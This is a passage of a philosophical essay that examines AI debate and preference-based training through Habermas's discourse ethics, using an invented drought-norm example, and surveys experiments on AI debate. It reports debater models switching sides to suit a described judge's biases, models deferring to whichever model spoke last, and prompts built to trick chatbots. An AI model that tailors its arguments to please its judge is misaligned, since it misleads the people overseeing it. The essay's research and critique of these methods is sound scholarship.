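Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, even if nobody involved is prejudiced against poorer students. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

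The drought norms can go the same way. Suppose that developers recruit judges from the city, the farms and the fishing villages in proportion to their populations, which is generous to the fishers, since few developers would look for judges across the border. Each judge reads a debate about one norm and either accepts or rejects it. The chances of acceptance below are invented:

| Group | People | Chance of accepting norm A | Chance of accepting norm B |
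|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Farmers | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fishers | 300 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **Average over all 102,300 people** | | **0.886** | **0.602** |
| **Least willing group** | | **0.05** | **0.6** |

The average for norm A is (100,000 × 0.9 + 2,000 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.05) ÷ 102,300, or 0.886. A system rewarded whenever a judge accepts its proposal does much better with A than with B, so training steers it towards a norm that 95% of the fishers reject. If every fisher accepted A, its average would rise only to 0.889.

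Averaging stops one eccentric judge from setting the standard and counts each person equally, but it can't show how much is at stake for each person. Imagine that judges compare A with B directly. Every city resident prefers A, but only by one unit of benefit, while every farmer and fisher prefers B by 60 units. A then wins almost 98% of the comparisons, even though the total benefit favours B by 138,000 units to 100,000. If the farmers and fishers had preferred B by only one unit each, the comparisons would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however much data it has.

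Ranking the norms by their least willing group reverses the result, because B scores 0.6 and A only 0.05. This ranking is closer to (U), under which a large gain for the city can't make up for a norm that the fishers could not accept. But it is only a rough substitute. (U) concerns individuals, and a group's average can hide one farmer whom a norm would ruin. (U) is also pass or fail, and on a strict reading B fails, because a 0.6 chance of acceptance means that two in five people in its least willing group still reject it.

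The bigger difference is that the table records how people respond after reading a debate alone, whereas (U) concerns what they could freely and jointly accept after arguing with one another. Some of the fishers who reject B might accept it after hearing from a family without drinking water, and some city residents who accept A might change their minds after meeting the fishers. Under the minimum rule, a group can also block any norm by refusing everything until it gets more than its share. In a practical discourse, its members would have to defend that refusal with reasons that others could recognise as good.

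Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a practical but partial solution. Their model learns a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and the range reflects how much people's judgements vary. Developers can look for responses with a wide range to find the kind of disagreement that Irving and Askell want systems to recognise. They can also train the system to raise the low end of the range instead of the middle.

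The researchers tried this on data in which some people had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless they were. They then counted how often the learned score favoured a harmful response over a safe one, using prompts that people had designed to trick chatbots into harmful responses. With ordinary training, it did so for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The disagreement here was between two goals, and nobody has shown that the method protects a minority of people equally well.

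The river example gives one reason for doubt. The bottom 1% of 102,300 people is 1,023 people, and there are only 300 fishers. If a norm ruined the fishers and suited everyone else, the score at the 1% mark would come from someone content with it. If the mark were moved to 0.1%, the score would come from a fisher, but then any 103 people could block a norm, whether or not they had a good reason.

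## Can one judge decide a moral question on behalf of everyone affected?

Suppose the developers have dealt with every problem in the training signal. The city judge reads a debate about drought norms with care, sees through the debaters' tricks, and rules that norm B, which allows a city a tenth of the river and requires compensation, is valid. Someone who accepts Habermas's theory can still object:

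1. A norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in open argument.
2. One judge's verdict that a norm is valid does not show that everyone affected could accept it.
3. So the verdict does not establish that the norm is valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest. Norm B may well be valid, and the judge may have good reasons for thinking so, but it would be a mistake to treat the verdict as settling whether the norm is valid.

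The objection is weaker when the judge rules against a norm. Under (U), one person's well-founded refusal is enough to defeat a norm. If the judge is among the people affected and cannot accept norm A for a reason that others would recognise as good, norm A is unlikely to be valid, whatever anyone else thinks. The judge's acceptance of a norm counts for much less, because it doesn't show whether the other 102,299 living people could accept it.

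Some philosophers ask for something similar from AI systems. Reuben Binns argues that anyone who makes decisions with algorithms should be able to justify the results by standards that all reasonable people could accept. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and build it in. Neither demands that everyone affected take part in every decision, but for both, one judge finding the case for norm B convincing would not be enough.

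Defenders of the single judge can deny premise 2 by arguing that a judge can work out what other people could accept. They can deny premise 1 if they think moral truth doesn't depend on acceptance. Or they can grant the argument and point out that courts routinely let one person decide.

### Putting oneself in everyone's place

A person can carry out other moral tests alone besides Kant's. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith advised people to examine their own conduct as a fair and well-informed spectator would. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides their place in society from them. T. M. Scanlon holds that a principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it. A person can check this by comparing the burden the principle puts on whoever it hurts most with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others.

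Any of these tests would make the city judge take the fishers seriously. Behind the veil of ignorance, the judge might turn out to be a fisher. The chance is only about 3 in 1,000, and a judge who knew that might still gamble on norm A. But Rawls's veil also hides the odds, and he argued that people would then protect themselves against the worst position. Scanlon's test leads to norm B more directly, because a fisher who loses a living under norm A has a stronger complaint than a city resident who gets less water under norm B.

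A single judge may even do better than a crowd, because a public meeting in a city short of water could shout down the fishers, whereas a patient judge would listen to them. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, concedes that discourse cannot by itself create the conditions in which everyone affected can really take part. People often lack the necessary institutions or education.

Habermas still insists on real dialogue, and he seems to have two reasons, one of which concerns knowledge. The judge can imagine losing an income, but will imagine it as a city resident would. People also change their minds about what they need while they talk. Habermas wants practical discourse to include criticism of the interpretations that lead people to see certain needs as their own interests. A fisher might begin by asking for money, then hear a neighbour speak and realise that their real fear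 is the village school closing. Before that conversation, even the fisher could not have given the judge a complete list of their interests.

The other reason concerns authority. Habermas writes that agreement depends on each individual's "yes" or "no", which nobody else can give for them, and that people who accept a norm understand themselves as its authors. On this view, even a perfect prediction that the fisher would say "yes" could not replace the fisher's own answer. Similarly, a bank has to ask a customer before making a transfer, even if it knows the customer would agree.

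If the judge lacks knowledge, the problem could shrink as debaters get better at explaining how other people see their lives, but better debaters wouldn't help if the judge lacks authority. The argument from authority is weaker, though, because (D) is about what people *could* agree to, and a good enough prediction could establish that. To rely on authority, Habermas would have to change premise 1 to say that everyone affected *has* accepted the norm, and then no norm that affects people not yet born could be valid. The main argument against the single judge is therefore the one from knowledge, which leaves open the possibility that a very well-informed judge could succeed.

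### The exchange with Rawls

Habermas's best-known dispute about solitary reasoning was with Rawls. In the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), the philosopher Thomas McCarthy points out that one person could go through the reasoning of Rawls's original position alone, because the people behind the veil of ignorance are self-interested bargainers who know nothing that would set them apart. McCarthy insists that arguments inside one person's head, or a theorist's, are "no substitute for real discourse".

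Habermas and Rawls debated this question in print in 1995. Habermas objected that Rawls's veil of ignorance deliberately removes the differences of outlook that people would otherwise have to work through with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also rebuked Rawls for thinking that a theorist could design a society's basic norms at a drafting table and then check the society against them, because he thought this took the job of criticism away from citizens. Rawls replied that the original position is only a device for thinking, and that citizens must hear one another's arguments and judge for themselves whether it is fair.

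Rawls's reply is a good defence of the original position, but it doesn't help the city judge much. If citizens have to discuss whether the device is fair, one person's use of it contributes to that discussion but doesn't end it. The judge could use the veil to prepare a verdict on norm B, but would still have to find out whether farmers and fishers thought the exercise had left out something that mattered to them.

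### Does dialogue differ from solitary reflection?

Some critics doubt that reasoning together differs much from reasoning alone. McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, distinguishes two readings of the dialogue in Habermas's principle (U). On the weak reading, each person affected judges the norm independently, and the norm is valid if their judgements coincide. On the strong reading, everyone affected makes a single judgement together. McMahon attributes the strong reading to Habermas and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that it is incoherent.

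If a norm's validity consisted in everyone's joint judgement, each participant would have to suspend judgement until all the others had given theirs. Nobody would then have a reason to judge the norm from their own perspective, and it's hard to see how anyone could go first. Nobody could ever be wrong to break a norm, either. A farmer who secretly opened a sluice at night to take extra water would be abolishing the water rules rather than breaking them.

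Habermas can fairly reply to the sluice example that the farmer has stopped obeying the rules, which isn't the same as rejecting them in argument. People often cheat on rules they think are fair. If the farmer does reject the rules, the others can ask whether the reasons are any good. But they need a standard for good reasons that is more than everyone's agreement, and McMahon's objection gives Habermas reason to explain where that standard comes from.

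The worry about going first seems less serious, because people can give provisional answers. A farmer can say "I could live with norm B if the fishers can," listen to the fishers, and then confirm or withdraw the answer. The final judgement is still the farmer's own, but it takes the fishers' answers into account. This reading falls between McMahon's two and is probably closest to what (U) requires.

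The choice of reading affects how hard the judge's task is. On the weak reading, the judge has to predict 102,300 separate answers, a large but clear task, and many of the answers will be alike. On the middle reading, the judge has to imagine a conversation among these people that never took place and predict how it would change their answers. On the strong reading, there are no individual answers to predict.

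The other main doubt about dialogue comes from a concession Habermas has to make. Because nobody can hold a real discussion with everyone a norm affects, he allows advocatory discourse, in which those present argue on behalf of those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a real discourse might therefore have only two participants, who might have to consider everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. If two people may imagine what all the others would accept, it's hard to see why one person may not do the same.

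This shows that it matters who the speakers are, not how many there are. A city resident trying to imagine a fisher's life will hardly do better with the help of a neighbour from the same street, but will do much better with the help of a fisher, who can correct the resident's mistakes. Habermas's own rules also limit the concession. Under one of them, nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded, so advocates may stand in for people who cannot take part, such as future people, but not for people who were simply not invited, such as the fishers across the border.

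AI debate, as it stands, is advocatory discourse for almost everyone affected, meaning that others argue on their behalf. One system may argue the fishers' case, perhaps very well, but no fisher can interrupt to correct its mistakes.

### A debate about (U)

In the debates so far, the judge has ruled on a norm directly. The debaters could instead argue about whether the norm passes (U). Irving and colleagues do not discuss this, but it is possible to build such a debate from their scheme of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. For a norm n, it would go like this:

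1. The first debater claims that everyone affected could accept n.
2. The second debater names an affected party p and an objection o that p could raise.
3. The first debater gives an answer a.
4. The judge rules on whether a meets the objection.

If H stands for the judge, as before, the norm passes when the first debater has a successful answer to every possible objection from every possible party:

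∀(p, o) ∃a : H(n, p, o, a) = yes

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". If the first debater must also find the norm, the condition becomes "there is a norm n such that, for every (p, o), there is an answer a that the judge accepts", which corresponds to a three-step debate in the 2018 scheme. More turns would let the second debater attack the answer, for instance by pointing out that the compensation fund would run out of money in the second year of a drought.

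AI debate suits (U) well. As Irving and colleagues describe it, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent has made several good points. Because (U) is a claim about every person, one unanswered objection is enough to defeat a norm, and the first debater can't rescue the norm by adding up small gains to city residents.

Debate also saves a great deal of time. If each of the 102,300 people had ten possible objections, there would be 1,023,000 pairs of a person p and an objection o to consider. As in the vacation debate, the judge hears only the pair that the opponent thinks most likely to succeed. The size of the group doesn't matter, so one fisher's objection can defeat the norm as easily as the objections of 300 fishers, whereas the fishers hardly affected the result when verdicts were averaged.

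Norm A would fall quickly. The second debater names a fisher who would lose a living and receive nothing, and the first debater has no answer, because norm A includes no compensation. Norm B is harder. Here are three of the objections that the second debater might consider, with invented rulings by the city judge and by the party concerned:

| Party | Objection | Best answer | Does the city judge accept it? | Does the party accept it? |
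|---|---|---|---|---|
| City laundry owner | A tenth of the river is too little to keep my business open | A larger share would cost other people their living | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer | My trees will die, and one year's lost harvest is only part of that | Compensation has to cover the trees too | Yes | Yes |
| Fisher | Money can't bring back a village once people have left | Most of the fish will survive, and the payments will help families to stay | Yes | No |

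The first debater has an answer that convinces the city judge in every row, so norm B passes. But the fisher doesn't accept the answer in the last row. The judge has decided on the fisher's behalf that surviving fish and some money are enough, so premise 2 of the original objection applies again, though to a much smaller question.

Even so, this is better than an ordinary verdict on norm B. The judge decides whether a particular answer meets a particular person's objection, which is easier to think about than whether a norm is valid. If the authority publishes the transcript, a fisher can see which objection the debaters discussed and where the judge went wrong.

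The design also depends on the second debater having information about what people would object to. Perfect play assumes it has this information, but a real system has only what it learned from its training data and any documents the authority supplies. A small fishing community in another country may have written down very little about why its members value their way of life, so the most damaging objection may never come up, however hard the second debater tries to win.

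In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. This could help here by letting the second debater argue that nobody knows whether the fishers could accept the answer, since nobody has asked them. To win, the first debater would need evidence, such as the minutes of a village meeting. Without it, the right outcome of the debate would be to go and ask. Irving and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to stop pleas of ignorance from winning every time. No authority can ask everyone about everything, so a judge who always demanded it would never approve a norm.

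### Letting the fisher rule

The most obvious repair is to let party p decide whether the answer meets p's objection. The test becomes:

∀(p, o) ∃a : H<sub>p</sub>(n, p, o, a) = yes

Here H<sub>p</sub> is the judgement of the person who raised the objection. The fisher's own "yes" or "no" would count, as Habermas wants, and the city judge would no longer decide what a fisher could accept.

But this gives every affected person a veto, which can be abused in the same way as a group's power to block norms under the minimum rule. A fisher could reject a good answer to try to get a larger payment, although a refusal made to bargain doesn't count under (U).

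Accepting the effects jointly is also a problem. Suppose the fisher would be satisfied if farmers had to stop pumping as well. Adding that requirement changes the norm and gives farmers a new objection. The debaters would have to debate the amended norm and keep revising it until nobody could defeat it. Even then, each party would have accepted it separately, which meets only McMahon's weak reading.

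Cost would also be an obstacle in training. If developers run hundreds of thousands of debates, they can't find the right fisher or farmer for each one. They would probably need a judge model for each group and would have to keep checking those models against real people.

Splitting the decision would avoid some of these problems. The fisher could rule on whether the answer meets the objection and give a reason for any refusal. The judge could then rule only on whether people in other positions could recognise that reason as a good one. The judge would reject a demand for a larger payment but would probably accept the loss of a village as a reason. The judge would still have considerable power, and a prejudiced one could dismiss the fisher's reason, but the judge could no longer declare the fishers satisfied without their agreement. Somebody else would still have to rule on behalf of people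 who can't be asked, such as future generations.

### If moral truth does not depend on agreement

Moral realists can reject the objection's first premise, because they hold that moral claims are true or false independently of what people accept. If they are right, norm B could be valid even though some fishers could never accept it, and a judge's verdict is evidence about whether it is valid, just as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence about a disease.

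Two philosophers defend this position against views like Habermas's. Cristina Lafont says that people who argue about a norm have to assume that there is a fact about whether it serves everyone's interests equally. She holds that their agreement is at best a sign of that fact and doesn't create it. David Enoch defends the stronger claim that there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone believes, wants or would agree to. On Lafont's view, a judge still has to find out about the fishers' interests, which the fishers are likely to know most about, whereas on Enoch's view even their well-informed refusal need not count against a norm.

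Habermas replies that moral realism used to rest on belief in a divinely created order or in natural law, and that it has lost this support. He thinks agreement helps to make moral norms valid because, unlike facts about nature, they belong to a social world made up of people's relations with one another. This is not an adequate answer to Enoch, whose realism relies on neither God nor natural law. The case of the farmer at the sluice also gives some support to Lafont, because Habermas needed a standard for good reasons beyond agreement itself.

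Even if the realists are right, one judge's verdict may be weak evidence that a norm is valid. Suppose norm B has a 50% chance of being valid. If a judge approves 80% of valid norms and 20% of invalid ones, approval raises that probability to 80%. But a city judge may be too ready to approve norms that bring water to the city. If this judge approves 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones, approval raises the probability to only about 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)).

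A fisher's approval could be stronger evidence that a norm is valid, because people are more convincing when they agree to something that harms them than when they agree to something that benefits them. Suppose a fisher is suspicious of all diversions and approves only 50% of valid norms, but also only 10% of invalid ones. The fisher's approval then raises the probability that a norm is valid from 50% to 83%, even though the fisher rejects more valid norms than the city judge does.

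All these figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without known correct answers to check against. But developers can at least notice when a judge stands to gain from the verdict, and look for someone who doesn't. So a realist who rejects Habermas's theory still has good reason to ask the fishers.

### The comparison with courts

Courts regularly let one person decide matters that affect many others. A judge may rule on a water dispute between a city and a farming district, and the ruling binds the losing side even if that side could never accept it. Irving and colleagues compare AI debate with legal argument, in which experts explain technical details to judges and juries who know little about the subject.

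A court applies law made by other people. In Habermas's political theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, legitimate law begins in open public discussion in the press, in associations and among citizens generally. Parliament then debates the opinions formed there and turns them into law. When this works well, citizens can accept the law because of the reasons behind it. A court's authority to rule on a case depends on that earlier process, which involves far more people than the judge.

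The comparison therefore works for only one of the two debates about the river. If the people affected had already accepted norms for droughts, a single judge could reasonably decide how those norms apply to this drought. Habermas mentions two principles for applying norms impartially: consider all the relevant aspects of the case, and keep the means in proportion to the ends. A careful judge helped by two strong debaters could probably follow both. But a judge who decides which norms should govern droughts is doing the work of a parliament alone.

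Courts make law too, especially in countries where earlier rulings bind later ones, so the line between making norms and applying them is less sharp than Habermas would like. But courts usually publish their reasons, higher courts can overturn their rulings, and a parliament can often change the law afterwards. A verdict in AI training also affects later cases, but the people in those cases can't read it or appeal against it.

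The parties to a court case also have a right to be heard, and they normally choose and instruct their own lawyers. In AI debate, each system chooses what to argue, so neither has to present the fishers' case. If both systems expect the city judge to favour norm A, both may argue for it.

The comparison is least helpful for the fishers, who live in another country. They didn't elect the parliament that makes the city's water law, and they may never have heard its public debates. Even a real court that applied this law faultlessly would impose on them a rule they had no part in making. Countries that share a river often deal with this by treaty, and a treaty can name an arbitrator.

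That suggests a better argument for the single judge than the comparison with ordinary courts. The city, the farmers and the fishers might not agree on a norm for droughts, but they might all accept a norm that lets one judge settle their disputes within limits they had discussed together. Habermas allows something close to this when only particular interests are at stake. He thinks compromise is then enough, if the procedure for reaching it is morally justified. The judge's rulings could still be mistaken, but the losers would have accepted the judge's authority to make them. The fishers would probably not accept a judge the city had chosen alone.

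## What have experiments with AI debate on moral and contested questions found?

The city judge is hypothetical, and real judges might be fairer or more biased. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people judged AI debates on moral questions. Carro and colleagues surveyed earlier work in October 2026, and the only debate experiment they listed on subjective questions used an AI model as the judge. The evidence therefore comes from experiments with AI judges on moral questions and human judges on factual questions, some of them controversial.

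### Debaters that know who is judging

Many of the same researchers had run that experiment in 2025, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They began with 300 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Fifty were questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

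The researchers put each question five times to each of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and took each model's most common answer as its opinion. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer. This left 145 questions.

Next, they told each model that it had to persuade a judge, described the judge, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's own opinion. For example, when a model had put duty ahead of retribution, they described a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they were given no description. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times.

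An opponent didn't reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected to advise the judge without an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected a debate.

A debater that behaved like this in front of a city judge would argue for the diversion even if it would otherwise have opposed it. In the experiment, the unpopular side still had an advocate because the researchers assigned it to the other model. The original game does not assign sides. Developers could add this rule so that the fishers' case always had an advocate, but this might force a debater to argue against its own opinion.

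These models had no training in debate and only a short description of the judge. A model trained on thousands of verdicts from city residents would have far more opportunity to learn what those residents like to hear.

The experiment doesn't show whether switching sides wins debates, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play the characters in the descriptions and was instructed to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their own opinions. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

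A simpler explanation is that debaters who argued for their own opinions won because the judge already agreed with them. The debaters shared at least some priorities, such as putting the law ahead of a promise, and the judge, as another language model, may have shared them too. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed, it rated those that went against the model's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the better arguments tended to lose, something besides the arguments probably affected the verdicts, such as the judge's existing agreement, although GPT-5 and the judge may have applied different standards.

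### Did the arguments decide the verdicts?

The researchers also measured how often the judge chose the same side of a question when different models argued it. The figure was 85.9% when the debaters took turns, 84.5% when they spoke simultaneously, and 77.7% with a single adviser. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 58% to 64%, because coin tosses usually give one side a small majority.

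The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They may be right, but they didn't record the judge's views before the debates. A judge with no opinion would also keep choosing the same side if that side always had the better arguments. Some questions probably had such a side, since the set included easy cases, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. The debaters' skill also made some difference, because o3 won more debates than it lost against every opponent.

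Having two judges with opposite opinions read the same debates could help separate these explanations. If each judge ruled for the side it already favored, the judges' opinions would determine most of the verdicts. Whoever chose the city judge would then largely have chosen the norm for droughts, and better debaters would change little.

Speaking order affected who won, although it has no bearing on which moral position is right. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models. Developers can reduce this effect by having the debaters speak simultaneously or by running each debate in both orders.

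### Models that have to agree

Researchers can also study moral argument between AI models without a judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had most divided the forum's commenters. In most of the experiments, two models each gave a verdict, such as "the poster was at fault" or "nobody was at fault", and had up to four rounds to agree.

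This seems closer to Habermas's practical discourse than to a contest before a judge, because the participants are supposed to convince each other. But the outcome depended heavily on which models took part. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 0.6% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini revised its own in 41.2%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 revised 3.1% of its verdicts and Claude 28.2%. So when GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed, they almost always agreed on GPT-4.1's first verdict. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient than Gemini, initially finding the poster blameless in around 80% of cases, compared with about half for Gemini.

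GPT-4.1 was much less likely to stick to its position when the models took turns. On the same dilemmas, the two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Turn-taking produced much more agreement overall, so a developer who wanted agreement would choose it, but some of the increase seems to come from models deferring to whichever one had just spoken.

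To compare the models' reasons, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. Models that agreed on a verdict shared about three of the five, and when a debate moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap in values grew by 30% to 60%. This bears somewhat on Finlayson's question about whether people have to accept a norm for the same reason, since agreement on the verdict went together with more similar reasons. But a model that adopts its opponent's verdict has seen its opponent's explanation and may simply repeat it, so the overlap is weak evidence that the reasons persuaded it.

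The instructions also affected the results. When the researchers told the models to prioritize convincing their opponent, much as debaters in AI debate must convince a judge, the models revised fewer verdicts and agreed much less often. This fits Habermas's view of argument as a cooperative competition. But when the instructions gave agreement the same weight as correctness, the models revised more verdicts without reaching agreement more often.

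The researchers ran each experiment once, and newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the exact rates may not hold today. A more lasting limitation is that each post gives only one party's account of a quarrel. If the poster complains about a roommate, the roommate can't correct the story, however carefully the models discuss it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has the same limitation because it also used first-person accounts. It gave AI agents different personas and had those who disagreed debate 131 relationship dilemmas.

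### Judges that take sides

A judge might reasonably decide that neither side has won a debate on a question that divides people. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested how often AI judges do so. They collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. When they selected questions based on people's answers, they generally kept only those where no more than 70% gave the same answer.

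Five models first answered the questions directly and could reply that a question was debatable. Two copies of each model then debated the two answers over three rounds, and a third copy judged the debate and could declare a tie. The models were neutral less often when judging a debate than when answering directly, both on moral dilemmas and on most other kinds of question. There were exceptions, such as one small Llama model that became more neutral about cultural norms after debate.

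A developer who sees a model give users a balanced answer about drought norms could easily be misled, because the same model might still favour one side when it judges a debate on the subject. The usual rules of AI debate would make the problem worse, because they require the judge to pick a winner. In a preliminary test, even a model answering directly seldom stayed neutral unless the instructions offered neutrality as an option.

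Radharapu and colleagues also changed the debaters while keeping the same judge, and the judge's rate of ties hardly changed. They infer that AI judges keep their initial stance whoever argues. The tie rate alone doesn't establish this, since a judge could declare ties equally often while changing which side it favoured in the other debates. But their inference is consistent with the steady verdicts of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

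Radharapu and colleagues report that the judges often reasoned like utilitarians, for instance by giving priority to saving more lives. In one dilemma, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients, and doctors can save them with another patient's bone marrow, but the procedure would paralyse that patient. A judge that decides this case by counting four against one would probably also count 100,000 city residents against 300 fishers in the river case, and (U) doesn't allow anyone to settle the matter by counting.

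More ties would not necessarily make a judge better. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may want a model to take a side on some questions that divide people. Under (U), a norm is invalid if the fishers have good reason to reject it, even if everyone else is evenly divided, so a judge that called that debate a tie would also be wrong.

### Human judges on factual claims

People may be easier to persuade than these models, and there is some evidence of this from factual disputes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. They judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half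 the time, and answered again. The table shows how often they were right:

| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points, even though they began with opposing views. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over the adviser was small enough to be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, using AI judges.

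This is probably the most encouraging result for defenders of the single judge, because it suggests that a person's outlook doesn't have to determine their verdict. The judges could also question the debaters, which the original game doesn't allow. A conscientious city judge with that power could ask what would happen to the fishers even if neither debater had mentioned them. But scientific papers could establish whether the COVID-19 claims were true. Papers could also establish how many fish a diversion would kill, but not whether the fishers should have to bear the loss.

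Rahman and colleagues then built AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. It is good news when an imitation outperforms the original on factual questions, but the same gap would be a reason for concern on moral ones. If developers used an AI model to predict what fishers could accept, and its verdicts differed from those of real fishers, they would have no answer key for checking whether the model's verdicts were better.

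In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found a problem that arises when people know the AI's answer before they check it. In their main experiment, which did not use debate, they showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and told them that the answers were right most of the time. The participants then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

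Doing their own research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Half the participants received AI-written advice on what to look up, which didn't help. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer unchecked. In a pilot with 192 people and a weaker model, those who read a short debate with one turn per side scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. The model alone scored 75%.

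Something similar could happen at the water authority. An official would usually read the trained system's recommendation of norm A first and ask for a debate later, if at all. The debate might then make the official more confident in norm A without providing a better reason for it. A longer debate might prevent this, but Recchia and colleagues did not test one.

Deferring to the AI is also less of a problem on factual questions than on moral ones. A person who knows no Lojban is wise to trust a system that is usually right. But a fisher who agrees to norm A only because the system recommended it has not judged whether they could accept its effects, which is the test in (U).

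In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues tested, rhetorical tactics had an estimated effect of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so the true effect could be slight or quite large. The estimates for the four individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a tactic. Those who did so chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time.

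The human judges were right in 63% of cases when the side with the true answer spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead favoured the second speaker. Whether people and AI judges really differ in this way matters because developers use AI judges in place of people. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order for each, so the gap in accuracy may come from the stories themselves.

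Liu and colleagues also found that judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. In a drought debate, that would help only with factual points such as water levels and fish stocks.

### What a test with human judges could measure

Researchers could look for many of the same faults in moral debates without knowing the right answers. If a judge accepts norm A when the city's advocate speaks first but rejects it when the fishers' advocate does, at least one of those verdicts is unjustified, whatever the moral truth is. The same is true if a verdict changes when one side adds empty jargon.

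A change in support for a norm would be harder to interpret. If a debate raised support for norm A from 63% to 70%, the figures alone would not show whether people had understood the problem better or had given in to a persuasive speaker.

Irving and colleagues suggested a test in 2018 that partly avoids this difficulty. Researchers would choose a subject on which people tend to be biased when they answer alone, and see whether debates with more steps reduce the bias. For the drought norms, they could tell half of a group of city residents that norm A would bring water to their own city, and the other half that it would bring water to a distant one. If 80% of the first half and 50% of the second accepted norm A, the 30-point gap would measure favouritism, and debate would help if it made the gap smaller.

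The nearest existing experiments did not ask a judge to choose between two debaters. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) examined how AI and human influence affected the moral decisions of 165 people. The Google DeepMind tool to which Habermas objected mediates discussion within a group.

Even a successful test of this kind would leave out the fishers. If 80% of the city residents came to accept norm A for both cities, the gap would disappear and the residents would be impartial between the two cities, but they would still approve a norm under which the fishers lose their living. To find out whether fishers could accept norm A, researchers would have to include fishers among the judges, report their verdicts separately, and ask those who refused why.

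## Do several judges do better than one, and what if they disagree?

If fishers sit beside city residents as judges, somebody has to combine their verdicts into one. Irving and colleagues suggested a panel of judges in 2018 for a different reason. They worried that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and thought a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be more reliable than one person's verdict. They also considered giving better judges more weight. Developers could identify them by how often they agree with the majority, or by separate tests, since psychologists have partly predicted this bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

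That panel is meant to correct mistakes. A panel along the river would also have to show what different people could accept, and a rule for combining verdicts can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

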